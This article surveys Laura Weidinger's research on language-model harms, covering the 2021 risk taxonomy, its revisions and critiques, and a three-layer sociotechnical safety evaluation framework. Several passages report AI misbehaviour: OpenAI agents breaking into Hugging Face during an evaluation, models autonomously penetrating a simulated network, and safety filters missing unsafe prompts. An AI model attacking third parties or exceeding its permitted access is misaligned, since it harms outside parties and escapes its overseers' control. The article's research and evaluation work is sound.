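# Laura Weidinger on the harms of language models and how to evaluate AI safety

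## Who Laura Weidinger is and what her work set out to do

Laura Weidinger is a researcher in AI ethics and safety. She is known for her work at Google DeepMind on the harms that language models can cause and on ways to test for them. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. In 2023 she led a second team, which argued that testing a model by itself cannot show that it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses it and on the society around it. Most of this work was done in teams (the 2021 report has 23 authors), so a view in one of these papers belongs to the group unless Weidinger has also stated it alone.

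### Career and present position

Weidinger worked in technology policy and cognitive science before moving into AI. According to the notes to The Gradient's *Laura Weidinger* (2022), a podcast interview by Andrey Kurenkov, she worked on British and European technology policy as a policy executive at techUK, a trade association for the British technology industry. She then studied human learning at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Her master's degree, from the School of Mind and Brain at Berlin's Humboldt University, combined neuroscience, philosophy and cognitive science. By August 2022, when the interview came out, she was a senior research scientist at DeepMind and a doctoral candidate in the philosophy of science at Cambridge. According to The Gradient, her doctoral research was on approaches to measuring the ethics of AI systems.

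Two years later, Weidinger had risen one grade to staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she led research on new approaches to ethics and safety evaluation, according to the biography for her talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems* at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Her page *Selected Research* also lists contributions to several of the company's models, including Gopher and Gemini. Her home page, as stored in May 2026, names no employer, but this isn't evidence that she left, since people omit employers from personal pages for many reasons. The 2024 biography is still the firmer source for her position.

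Her employer is relevant to interpreting her work. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that much of the responsibility for finding and reducing risks falls on the organisations that build language models, partly because few outsiders had access to the raw models. If developers do this work, their researchers need enough independence to report bad news. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting dangers in new models. The team's move does not by itself show where any one researcher works, but it is relevant to the 2021 argument that developers should do much of the work of finding risks.

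### How a language model learns, and what it picks up

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training shows the model a batch of text, changes the parameters a little so that the model gives that text a higher probability, and then repeats the step an enormous number of times. Weidinger and colleagues set out the underlying formula in an appendix. The model treats the probability of a passage *w*, made up of *T* words, as a chain of predictions:

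p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. For "birds can fly", the model multiplies the probability that the sentence starts with "birds", the probability that "can" follows "birds", and the probability that "fly" follows "birds can". With invented values of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.2, the sentence would have a probability of 0.00002. To write new text, the model picks a next word based on the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always picking the most likely word tends to produce poor prose, so developers usually allow some variation. They can also train the model further for another goal, such as holding a conversation, as the makers of today's chatbots all do.

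The formula scores a model only on how closely its probabilities match the text, not on fairness, privacy or truth. If the text is prejudiced, a closer match means a more prejudiced model. Weidinger and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, in which it linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. Some prejudice shows up only across many outputs. For example, if a system writes fantasy stories and never invents a female villain, each story may be unobjectionable on its own.

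Language models can leak private data because they can store passages of their training text and repeat them. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies from the training data, and some contained details that identified real people. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda repeated names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training set, which led to a class-action lawsuit.

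Errors would remain even if developers removed every falsehood from the training text. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat", though nobody said so and it may well be false. This kind of training measures how likely a sentence is, not whether it is true. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are almost the same string of words, and one study found that two older models could not reliably tell such pairs apart.

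The 2021 report argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate one and be unprepared when it fails. The report gives no measurements to support this. If the argument holds, a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the harm it will do, and estimating that harm also requires knowing how people respond to the model.

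### Risk, harm, evaluation and "sociotechnical"

In this field, a harm is damage to people, society or the environment, and a risk is the possibility of that damage. An evaluation is any test or study meant to establish what a system does, including whether it causes a given harm. Weidinger calls her approach "sociotechnical", meaning that it treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. The term is older than AI research but has become fashionable there. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on the evaluation of generative AI, says that people in AI often dilute it. The term is now popular, but *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds that many evaluations still look only or mainly at the technical side.

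The 2021 report describes Amazon's attempt to build a system that ranked job applicants by their CVs, using the company's past hiring as training data. The model marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The developers corrected for such terms, but the model still favoured men because the hiring history did, and Amazon abandoned the project. In statistics, "bias" means the gap between a model's predictions and the true answers, so if past hiring decisions are taken as the true answers, a model that copied them perfectly would have no bias. It would still be badly biased in the sociotechnical sense, where bias means a skew that leads to unjust treatment. To detect this second kind, an evaluator has to ask where the "true answers" came from and what an employer will do with the ranking.

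### The setting in 2021

Researchers at Google and elsewhere were already arguing in public about large language models when Weidinger's first papers on them appeared. In March 2021 a group including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that ever larger models perpetuate stereotypes and harm the environment. VentureBeat reported that Google had fired both of its researchers who kept their names on the paper. DeepMind, which then had the same parent company as Google, was producing its own work on the subject.

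*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), on which Weidinger was third of six authors, argued that a system that only produces text can do harm by accident when its designers specify the wrong goal. Earlier work on AI accidents had mostly considered machines that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots. A designer's choices of data, training method and reward only approximate what the designer intends. The system learns from those choices, so its behaviour may depart from the intention where they do, without malice on anyone's part. Kenton and colleagues called this gap between intention and design misspecification. As an example, they cited a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a program to negotiate by practising against versions of itself. The reward counted successful deals but did not penalise language that people could not follow, and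 the program developed a way of bargaining that worked against its earlier versions but was incomprehensible to humans. The case illustrates the mechanism more than the danger, since nobody was harmed and the language was an artificial one. Kenton and colleagues expected the same to happen with natural language, where they worried most about deception, manipulation and harmful content.

Kenton and colleagues considered only harm that follows directly from a designer's mistake. They listed what this left out: malicious use, users who misunderstand a system or trust it too much, worse performance for speakers of some languages and dialects, unfairly distributed benefits, and job losses. The 2021 classification, which DeepMind started in autumn 2020 and finished the following summer, covers all of these. Four of the six researchers on the Kenton paper also worked on it. The classification leaves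 out risks that depend on capabilities still several years away, and refers readers to the Kenton paper for some of them.

DeepMind published the classification on 8 December 2021, the same day as its paper on Gopher, then its largest language model. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced both, together with a third paper on a design that needed less energy to train and made a model's output easier to trace to its sources. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was the largest in a series that began at 44 million, so the team could see which abilities improved with size. Larger models did better at reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language. They gained little in logical reasoning, though later models do much better at it. Some faults persisted at every size, including repetition, stereotypes and confidently stated falsehoods. In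 one published exchange, Gopher gave wrong answers about a tennis champion, the geography of South America and a famous equation, and denied being unsure of any of them.

It was unusual to publish a catalogue of possible harms alongside the model that might cause them. Weidinger and colleagues said they wrote it to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide researchers trying to reduce the risks. They did not weigh the harms against the benefits, so they reached no conclusion about whether anyone should build such models.

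### Two questions

Weidinger writes on her home page that she wants to "develop and establish methods for early risk assessment" to make AI systems safer and the people who build them more accountable. In the 2024 talk, she argued that current safety evaluation may miss hazards because it leaves out context, such as "who uses the system and to what end".

These two aims conflict, because early assessment happens before a system is in wide use, when much of the context does not yet exist. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 how hard it is to identify the communities a model will affect before anyone has settled on a product or a group of users. One option is to study people using a system under controlled conditions, or to simulate them. The 2024 talk lists the drawbacks: accuracy is expensive, participants may not resemble the eventual users, and researchers need participants' consent.

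Since 2021, Weidinger has worked on two main questions, and the first is which harms to look for. A developer who looks for one harm at a time can make another worse. For example, tools that detect toxic language wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than that of others, so a company that uses them to clean up a model's output may silence the people it meant to protect. To avoid this, she set out to draw up a broad list of harms before testing begins.

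The second question is how to tell whether a given system causes those harms. In 2021 standard tests existed for only some of the risks on the list. Rae and colleagues singled out the case in which a person believes a falsehood that a model produces, which no test of the model's text alone can detect. Weidinger and colleagues wanted methods from outside computer science, such as experiments on how people interact with chatbots, and fieldwork like two researchers' study of predictive policing in the New Delhi police. They also saw that, even with a sound measurement, someone would still have to decide what score is good enough for release, and people disagree about which sentences even count as toxic.

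## The classification of 21 risks from language models

Weidinger and colleagues named a cause for each of their six areas, because risks with the same cause may share a remedy. They drew on news reports, their own experience, and research in AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies. They labelled eleven risks "observed", meaning there was already good evidence of them, and ten "anticipated", meaning no one had yet established how likely they were and when they would matter.

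### The six areas

An asterisk marks a risk that the 2021 paper labelled as anticipated. Most of the examples are invented exchanges from the paper.

| Area | Cause | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust or toxic language from its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | A model can say in English whether dolphins are mammals, but not in Czech |
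| Information hazards | The model predicts private or dangerous facts that its training text contains or implies | Leaking private information; inferring private information\*; leaking or inferring other sensitive information\* | A model gives out someone's home address |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality statements | Spreading false information; causing material harm, such as through bad medical advice; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | A model tells someone with symptoms of an aneurysm that they are probably hungover |
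| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | Cheaper disinformation\*; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation\*; code for cyberattacks or weapons\*; illegitimate surveillance and censorship\* | A model poses as a relative to get someone's bank details |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the model directly | Unsafe reliance on human-like systems\*; exploitation of users' trust\*; stereotypes from a product's implied gender or ethnicity | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
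| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental damage from running models; inequality and worse jobs\*; damage to creative economies\*; unequal access to benefits | A customer-service worker ends up checking a chatbot's answers, at a faster pace and with less autonomy |

In the first area, a model that closely matches its training text can exclude people as well as stereotype them. If most of the training text describes a family as a married man and woman with children, a model that always picks the most likely next word will describe a family that way every time. The same tendency also produces errors, which can contribute to misinformation. GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

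Information hazards come from true statements, while misinformation harms come from false or poor ones, so similar cases can fall in different areas. A model that accurately describes a reliable method of suicide falls under information hazards. Under misinformation, the paper's example of harmful advice is a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 that told a fictitious patient they should kill themselves. Greater accuracy might prevent some misinformation harms, but it would not prevent harm from an accurate description of a suicide method.

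The risk from malicious uses depends on what a model adds to methods criminals already have. Sending a million scam emails was cheap before language models, so Weidinger and colleagues expected little saving there. But they thought a model could personalise the messages and converse with each target until it was clear who was gullible, which is work scammers otherwise do themselves.

The sixth area contains the least direct harms. Weidinger and colleagues thought mass unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more worried that automation would create a few well-paid jobs in developing technology and many badly paid ones in checking its output. They also cited a claim by Amazon Web Services that running models accounted for 90% of its demand for machine learning. If that's typical, measuring only the energy used in training misses most of the environmental impact.

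### From cause to remedy

Leaks of private data show how the classification connects a cause to possible remedies. Suppose someone posts another person's phone number online. A developer copies that page into a language model's training text, and the model stores the number while learning to predict the page. Later, the model prints the number for a stranger. The number's owner may never have used a language model. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-2 disclosed phone numbers and email addresses without any malicious prompting, and that the coding tool Copilot leaked working access keys for software services. Their paper, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, is the version of the classification published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

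The most direct remedy is to remove the number before training. This is hard to do thoroughly with text copied from the web, where private facts come in no standard format. A developer can also change the training procedure by using differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from the result. In its simplest form, the requirement is:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

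Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, and S is any set of possible trained models. The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make. At ε = 0.1, adding a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, so a model can hardly memorise that record. But the guarantee is weaker for a phone number that appears in fifty records. By 2022, researchers had used the method to adapt only small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work for training a large model from scratch on web text.

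Neither remedy stops a model from correctly inferring a person's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in what other people have written, even if its training text never mentions that person. Developers can't delete a fact that isn't in the data, so they would have to prevent the model from making such inferences or restrict the applications that use them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore listed leaking and inferring private information as separate risks, although the victim may not notice any difference.

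Some remedies for one harm worsen others. Training a model to avoid toxic language can make it perform worse for marginalised groups whose speech toxicity filters wrongly flag, and the paper's main example is speakers of African American English. If developers block whole subjects, so that a model won't answer questions about the Holocaust but will discuss the Cultural Revolution, the model may offend fewer people, but it is a worse source of history and may help to erase knowledge that people need. A developer who measured only toxicity would count both changes as improvements.

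### The 2022 and 2023 revisions

The 2022 version kept the six areas but renamed the first "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". Weidinger and colleagues merged some risks, such as leaks of private information and leaks of other sensitive information, and separated manipulation from attempts to get private information out of users. The abstract still gives the total as 21 risks, but the text has headings for 20.

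Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed. Unequal access to benefits moved the other way, although the summary table in the same paper still cites evidence for it. The labels are therefore a rough guide to the evidence in each year, and a single change does not mean much.

The 2023 revision was a larger change. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the classification to images, audio and video so that they could use it to survey existing safety tests. They combined their earlier work with other researchers' lists. The new areas were:

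- representation and toxicity
- misinformation
- information and safety
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

"Human autonomy and integrity" includes much of the old area on human-computer interaction. The new heading refers to what a person could lose, whereas the old one referred to the setting where the harm happens. The area also covers using someone's likeness without consent and training on an artist's work without permission. Defamation now has its own entry under malicious use, while surveillance and censorship no longer do.

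The revision also added exploitative data work to the classification. People who label examples for AI companies are often paid little, and some have to look at violent or abusive material. The 2021 paper had mentioned these workers only to exclude them from its scope.

### What the 2021 paper left out

Weidinger and colleagues limited the 2021 paper to harms from operating a model. They excluded most harms from training, including the treatment of data workers, the ethics of hardware supply chains and energy use. They also excluded superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intelligence) and capabilities they thought were several years away. These limits were reasonable for a paper on the models of 2021, but five years later some of the excluded capabilities exist.

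In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in doesn't fit well in the 2021 classification, because "malicious uses" requires a person who intends harm, and the break-in did not depend on one. The 2023 revision comes closer, because its definition of harms to human autonomy includes AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control". But none of the specific risks listed under that definition describes an agent that attacks a third party. "Security threats" doesn't fit well either, since it covers systems that help someone else carry out an attack.

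The incident fits better with Kenton and colleagues' work on misspecified goals. Other classifications can also include it, such as a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, described in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), that sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Such a scheme can record an attack by an AI system without identifying a human culprit, though someone would still have to decide whether to call the agents' behaviour intentional.

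### How well the paper foresaw later harms

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues labelled code for cyberattacks as anticipated. They expected coding tools to need less human help and to become able to write simple working programs. Criminals could then use the tools to make malware. They kept the label in 2022. In 2023 the corresponding example, code for hacking into government systems, was still marked as hypothetical.

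In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access. The result doesn't measure how often criminals succeed against real companies. Still, breaking into a hardened network is far harder than writing simple malware, so the 2021 paper was right that language models could help with cyberattacks but greatly underestimated how capable they would become.

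The 2021 paper also classed overreliance on human-like agents as an "anticipated" risk. People might credit a fluent chatbot with empathy or good judgement and then use it for something it couldn't safely do, such as therapy. Character.AI, which offered AI companions, later faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The lawsuits don't by themselves prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, but they show that the paper had identified a serious concern before such products were widely used.

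The match is incomplete, however, because the 2021 passage on overreliance is mostly about misplaced confidence in what a chatbot can do and doesn't discuss children specifically. The psychological harm it describes is disappointment. By 2023 Weidinger and colleagues had broadened overreliance to include emotional dependence, though they marked their example, the loss of skills such as critical thinking, as hypothetical. They used a separate category, persuasion and manipulation, for an assistant that persuades someone to harm themselves, and cited a real case.

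These successes are weaker evidence of foresight than they may seem, because the 2021 paper gave no probabilities or dates for its ten anticipated risks. Almost any later incident could count as a success, and a year without incidents would not show that the paper was wrong. It was most clearly useful for giving developers specific things to watch for, though it didn't show which of the ten risks to work on first.

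### Comparison with "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first and check, before development starts, whether a planned model serves the research goals and the values of the people it affects. Weidinger and colleagues mostly assumed the model already existed and asked what could go wrong when people used it. They cover more kinds of harm, especially deliberate misuse and the effects of conversation, but write much less about the costs of making a model.

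The two groups largely agree about prejudice in training text. Weidinger and colleagues cite the earlier paper by Bender and colleagues for the argument that models preserve the norms of one community at one moment, which may make those norms harder to change. Bender and colleagues put more weight on decisions made before training, and wanted developers to choose and document their data instead of "ingesting everything on the web". A company that follows this advice may have to use a smaller dataset, and perhaps a smaller model.

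They disagree mainly about whether to keep building larger models. Bender and colleagues encouraged research in other directions. Weidinger and colleagues reached no overall verdict, but they believed that "in each case, there are feasible paths to mitigation". The paper doesn't fully support that optimism. For damage to creative economies, for example, it describes how a model could replace an artist's work without breaking copyright law, but offers no tested way to prevent this. Weidinger and colleagues did accept that nobody may be able to give adequate assurances of safety for some very high-stakes uses, which would be a reason to keep models out of them.

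### Who has used the classification

In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues built a test whose main categories closely follow the 2021 areas. They collected instructions that a responsible model should refuse and examined how six models responded. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 248 of the 939 prompts concern information hazards, 243 malicious uses, 176 discrimination and toxicity, 155 misinformation, and 117 interaction with chatbots.

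The test has no category for the sixth area. This is reasonable, because refusing a request does nothing about lost jobs or carbon emissions, but a developer could pass the test without having looked at those harms. Even within the test's own categories, a good result may be weak evidence of safety. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) reports that models which refused some of the Do-Not-Answer requests still produced highly toxic text when tested another way.

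*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled by a team at MIT, used the 2022 version as the starting point for its own classification. The team chose it because it was among the most cited, covered areas that other lists had in common, and had been updated several times. They sorted risks from many other documents into its categories. The risks that did not fit included failures of AI systems themselves, the same gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposes.

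There are also signs that the work influenced policy and industry. The US standards agency NIST cites the group's work in its 2024 *Generative AI Profile*, which also covers people who treat AI systems as human or rely on them too much. OpenAI cited the 2021 paper in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. These citations show that people at both organisations knew the work, but not that either organisation would have acted differently without it.

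### Criticisms of harm classifications

Critics often object that researchers draw up lists of harms from theory and then look for cases to match. *RealHarm* (2025) argues that this can exaggerate some risks and miss others that turn up in real products. It instead reviews more than 700 reported incidents and builds a classification from 136 examples. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) similarly finds that few existing lists start from actual effects on people and society.

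The criticism only partly applies to the 2021 paper, which used news reports and separated observed from anticipated risks. Incident records are also biased, because they contain only events that have already happened and that someone thought worth reporting. They are unlikely to include a slow loss of job quality. A list made in 2021 from incidents alone would probably also have left out autonomous cyberattacks.

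A study of children's safety gives some support to both sides. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) drew up categories from expert guidelines and then checked them against 90 relevant incidents. Most incidents fell into categories the experts had already named, which suggests that lists drawn up in advance can work well. But the guidelines were written specifically about children, and Kong argues that most safety tests neglect them. The 2021 paper, for instance, mentions cheating in exams only as a form of fraud and doesn't discuss how it affects a student's education.

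Kong also tested three versions of Llama Guard, a model that screens requests for safety, on 65 unsafe and 65 safe prompts about education. The filters caught only about half of the unsafe ones. In one case, all three accepted a request for answers to science questions before an exam. The test was small, used machine-written prompts, and measured the filters more than any classification. It suggests that a general safety filter can miss harms that matter mainly to one group.

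Other critics want to know how common each harm is and whom it affects, which a list of categories leaves out. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) builds on the work of Weidinger's team by adding this information for reported incidents. A company with a limited budget needs both facts to set priorities, although counts of reported incidents will understate harms that victims don't notice.

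*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) raises a more basic problem with existing lists. A risk may turn into a harm only under certain conditions, and the lists have no systematic way to record them. The paper proposes a card for each risk, which people can then apply to a particular model in a particular use. False medical information, for example, is more dangerous in an app for patients than in a tool for writing fiction, even if the same model runs both. Weidinger and colleagues had already said in 2021 that what counts as safe enough may depend on the application. An evaluator can learn from a classification to look for false medical information, but still has to find out who will read it and whether they will act on it.

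## Why testing the model alone is not enough

In their 2023 paper on safety evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues proposed supplementing tests of the model with studies of the people who use a system and of the institutions around them.

### An idea from safety engineering

The team took this idea from system safety, an approach to engineering that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out in a 2012 book. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes. Engineers checked separately how each part or step could fail, and treated these checks together as a check of the whole. This works poorly where people and software can interact in many ways, because an accident can happen without any part failing.

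Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, receives the correct figure for an adult, and gives that amount to a child. A test of factual accuracy would count the chatbot's answer as a success. To find the danger, an evaluator would have to know that parents use the chatbot and don't always mention a child's age.

### The three layers

Weidinger and colleagues divided evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the context than the one before.

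| Layer | What evaluators study | Methods | Main weakness | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data, its filters and its output | Human ratings of output, standard tests (benchmarks), adversarial testing | Leaves out who uses the system and why | The company that builds the model |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system, and how well it works for them | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Costly, and small studies miss small effects | The company that builds the application |
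| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Causes are hard to isolate, and the best evidence may come too late | Governments and other outside groups |

Evaluators can do some work at every layer before a system is released, rather than treating the layers as successive stages. They can examine training data, run experiments on why people trust machines, and study the economic effects of similar technologies. The layers also overlap. Adversarial testing usually measures what a model can be made to produce, but an evaluator who records how hard the tester had to work also learns how much the system would slow down someone with bad intentions.

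One company often builds both the model and the application, as Google does with Gemini, and is then responsible for the first two layers. Responsibility for the third is harder to assign, because governments have a duty to protect the public over the long term, but the application's developer may hold the only detailed records of how people use it. The paper doesn't explain how a government would get those records if the company refused.

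### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The damage depended on the image, the journalists who believed it and the investors who reacted. Weidinger and colleagues cite the incident in their longest worked example, which examines misinformation at all three layers.

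At the capability layer, evaluators can compare a system's statements with Wikipedia or a fact database. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers learned by imitating people. But falsehood is a poor guide to whether something will mislead people. A genuine photograph attached to a false claim can fool many people, whereas nobody is fooled by an invented video of a cat scuba diving. The team therefore suggested also measuring how realistic an output looks and how much it matters politically, for example just before an election. Automatic scores for realism exist, but critics have found that some of them match human judgements poorly.

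At the human interaction layer, researchers show people the output and measure whether they believe it or change their views. Several studies the team cites found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. Such experiments can also reveal remedies that backfire. There is evidence that labelling some content as fake makes people more likely to believe unlabelled content, including false content. A capability test could confirm that a system labels its images correctly, but it would not detect this effect.

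At the systemic layer, evaluators ask whether false synthetic content is becoming common and whether the public is losing trust in the media. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. Such comparisons help separate the effect of an AI system from other changes happening at the same time. But they are only possible after release, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can directly measure harm to society before then.

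The example draws on separate studies of different systems, and nobody evaluated one model at all three layers. It shows that methods exist at each layer, but not that their combined results predict harm better than a capability test does. The paper also gives no rule for cases where results from different layers conflict, for instance when a model often invents facts but its users rarely believe them.

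### What the 2023 survey found

The team also counted existing safety evaluations. They included only those that they and the reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and that someone had already applied to a generative AI system, meaning one that produces new text, images, audio or video. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text. Across all kinds of harm, 75% of the evaluations covered text output, four covered audio and none covered video.

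The team thought this imbalance arose partly because systems that write text became popular first. It did not reflect where harm was likely. Audio training data, for example, probably contains more of some voices and dialects than others, so a system may produce worse speech in the rarer ones. In 2023 no test existed for this in generative AI systems, although researchers had already documented the same problem in speech recognition.

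*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), on which Weidinger was the last of 16 authors, repeated the count with a systematic search that ran to 15 December 2023. The search found more than 200 evaluations, including 95 of representation and toxicity harms, but still only four on audio and none on video. In both surveys, most evaluations tested capabilities, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Rauh and colleagues suggest this is partly because outsiders can often send questions to a company's model but can't inspect its training data or filters. Evaluations that included context were more common for socioeconomic harms and harms to human autonomy, which are hard to see in a model's output.

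Many of the tests were also narrow. In the first survey, 17% of the evaluations of representation harms measured whether a system associates men and women with particular occupations, and in the second, 23% did. The approach goes back to Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of test sentences that researchers designed for the specific problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Others then used them as general tests of social bias, and later work applied the same idea to images. A model could do well on these tests and still stereotype people by age, religion or disability.

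These counts reveal little about how much testing companies do. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies rarely publish safety results from tests with users, so some of the missing research on human interaction may have been done but not published. The counts are also three years old, so they are poor evidence about audio and video today. The focus on models seems to have persisted, though, since *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* found it again in 2026.

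### Limits that the team conceded

More tests at more layers would still leave some harms undetected. Evaluators can't look for a failure that nobody has imagined, and a general-purpose system has no fixed set of users or tasks to study. Weidinger and colleagues suggest thinking up likely uses, starting with the most dangerous, and testing those. Sometimes the measurement itself is harmful. To check whether a system works equally well for gay and straight users, for example, an evaluator may have to record people's sexual orientation.

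Every evaluation also involves value judgements. An evaluator has to turn a broad idea such as "bias" into something measurable, which researchers call operationalisation, and may do it badly. One test of harmful stereotypes counted associations between pairs of words, but some pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a high score could reflect harmless knowledge about Norway rather than prejudice. Someone must also decide what result is good enough for each application. The team wanted these thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

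Realistic evaluation is expensive. A researcher who spends months watching hospital staff use a system may learn a lot about that hospital, but can't repeat the study every time the developer changes the model. An automated benchmark is cheap enough to run every day, but it provides less information about real use. The team recommended combining the two. Evaluation is also more accurate once a system is in wide use, but by then the results have less influence on the design.

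Frequent testing is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If developers repeatedly train a model against a safety test, its score may rise without the model becoming safer. Weidinger and colleagues therefore distinguished tests that guide development from tests that provide assurance. Developers should not see the assurance tests or be able to reconstruct them, and separate people should run them. This separation only helps if the evaluators still have good access to the models.

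### Later papers on evaluation

In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues described Google DeepMind's experience of evaluating its models. They found frameworks valuable for organising a wide range of risks, types of output and goals, and reported that people who develop theories of evaluation and people who run tests benefit from working together. The account is useful because it comes from inside a large developer, but the company was describing its own practice, so it is weak evidence that the practice made any model safer.

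In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues looked to fields with longer experience, including transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They drew three lessons:

- Measurements have to apply to performance in the real world.
- Evaluators have to keep refining their measurements.
- The field needs institutions and shared norms for evaluation.

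Weidinger and her colleagues thought that the two common approaches, fixed benchmarks and one-off audits, were not enough, because the benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to and the audits rarely scale.

The comparison with medicine is weak because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, while a drug that passes its trials remains the same substance. The 2023 paper had already noted that unannounced updates can make the same test give different results when it is repeated. This strengthens the second lesson, since evaluators of AI systems have to keep updating their tests, but it makes a single approval before release less useful than it is for drugs.

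### Catastrophic risk and the case for capability tests

Separate communities have often studied present harms, such as discrimination, and possible catastrophes. Weidinger's teams argue that the two should share methods. The 2023 paper says that its approach also fits the "extreme" risks that some researchers expect from more capable systems. The 2024 paper on Google DeepMind's practice reports that similar methods, lessons and institutions apply to both established and emerging harms.

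Evaluators could, for example, study the risks of dangerous biological information at each layer before any attack occurs. At the capability layer, they would test whether a model can produce such information. At the human interaction layer, they could measure how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident while using the model as a laboratory assistant, or how hard it would be to misuse the model deliberately. At the systemic layer, they could model how a new biological hazard might spread.

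The strongest objection is that a capability test can sometimes settle the matter alone. If a harm can't happen unless a model has a certain capability, the probability of the harm is:

P(harm) = P(capability) · P(harm | capability)

If the model lacks the capability, the first factor is zero, and the context makes no difference. A model with no useful information about making pathogens can't help anyone make one. The objection is correct, so the claim that capability tests can't establish safety is too strong for harms of this kind. The objection doesn't apply to harms that need little capability, such as misinformation, because even a weak model can mislead people.

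Showing that a capability is absent is harder than showing that it is present. Weidinger and colleagues point out that even developers don't fully know what their models can do, and that users usually discover new failures after release. To use invented numbers, if there is a 5% chance that the tests missed a capability and a 10% chance that a model with it would cause harm, the remaining risk is 0.5%, which might be tolerable if the harm is minor but not if it is a pandemic.

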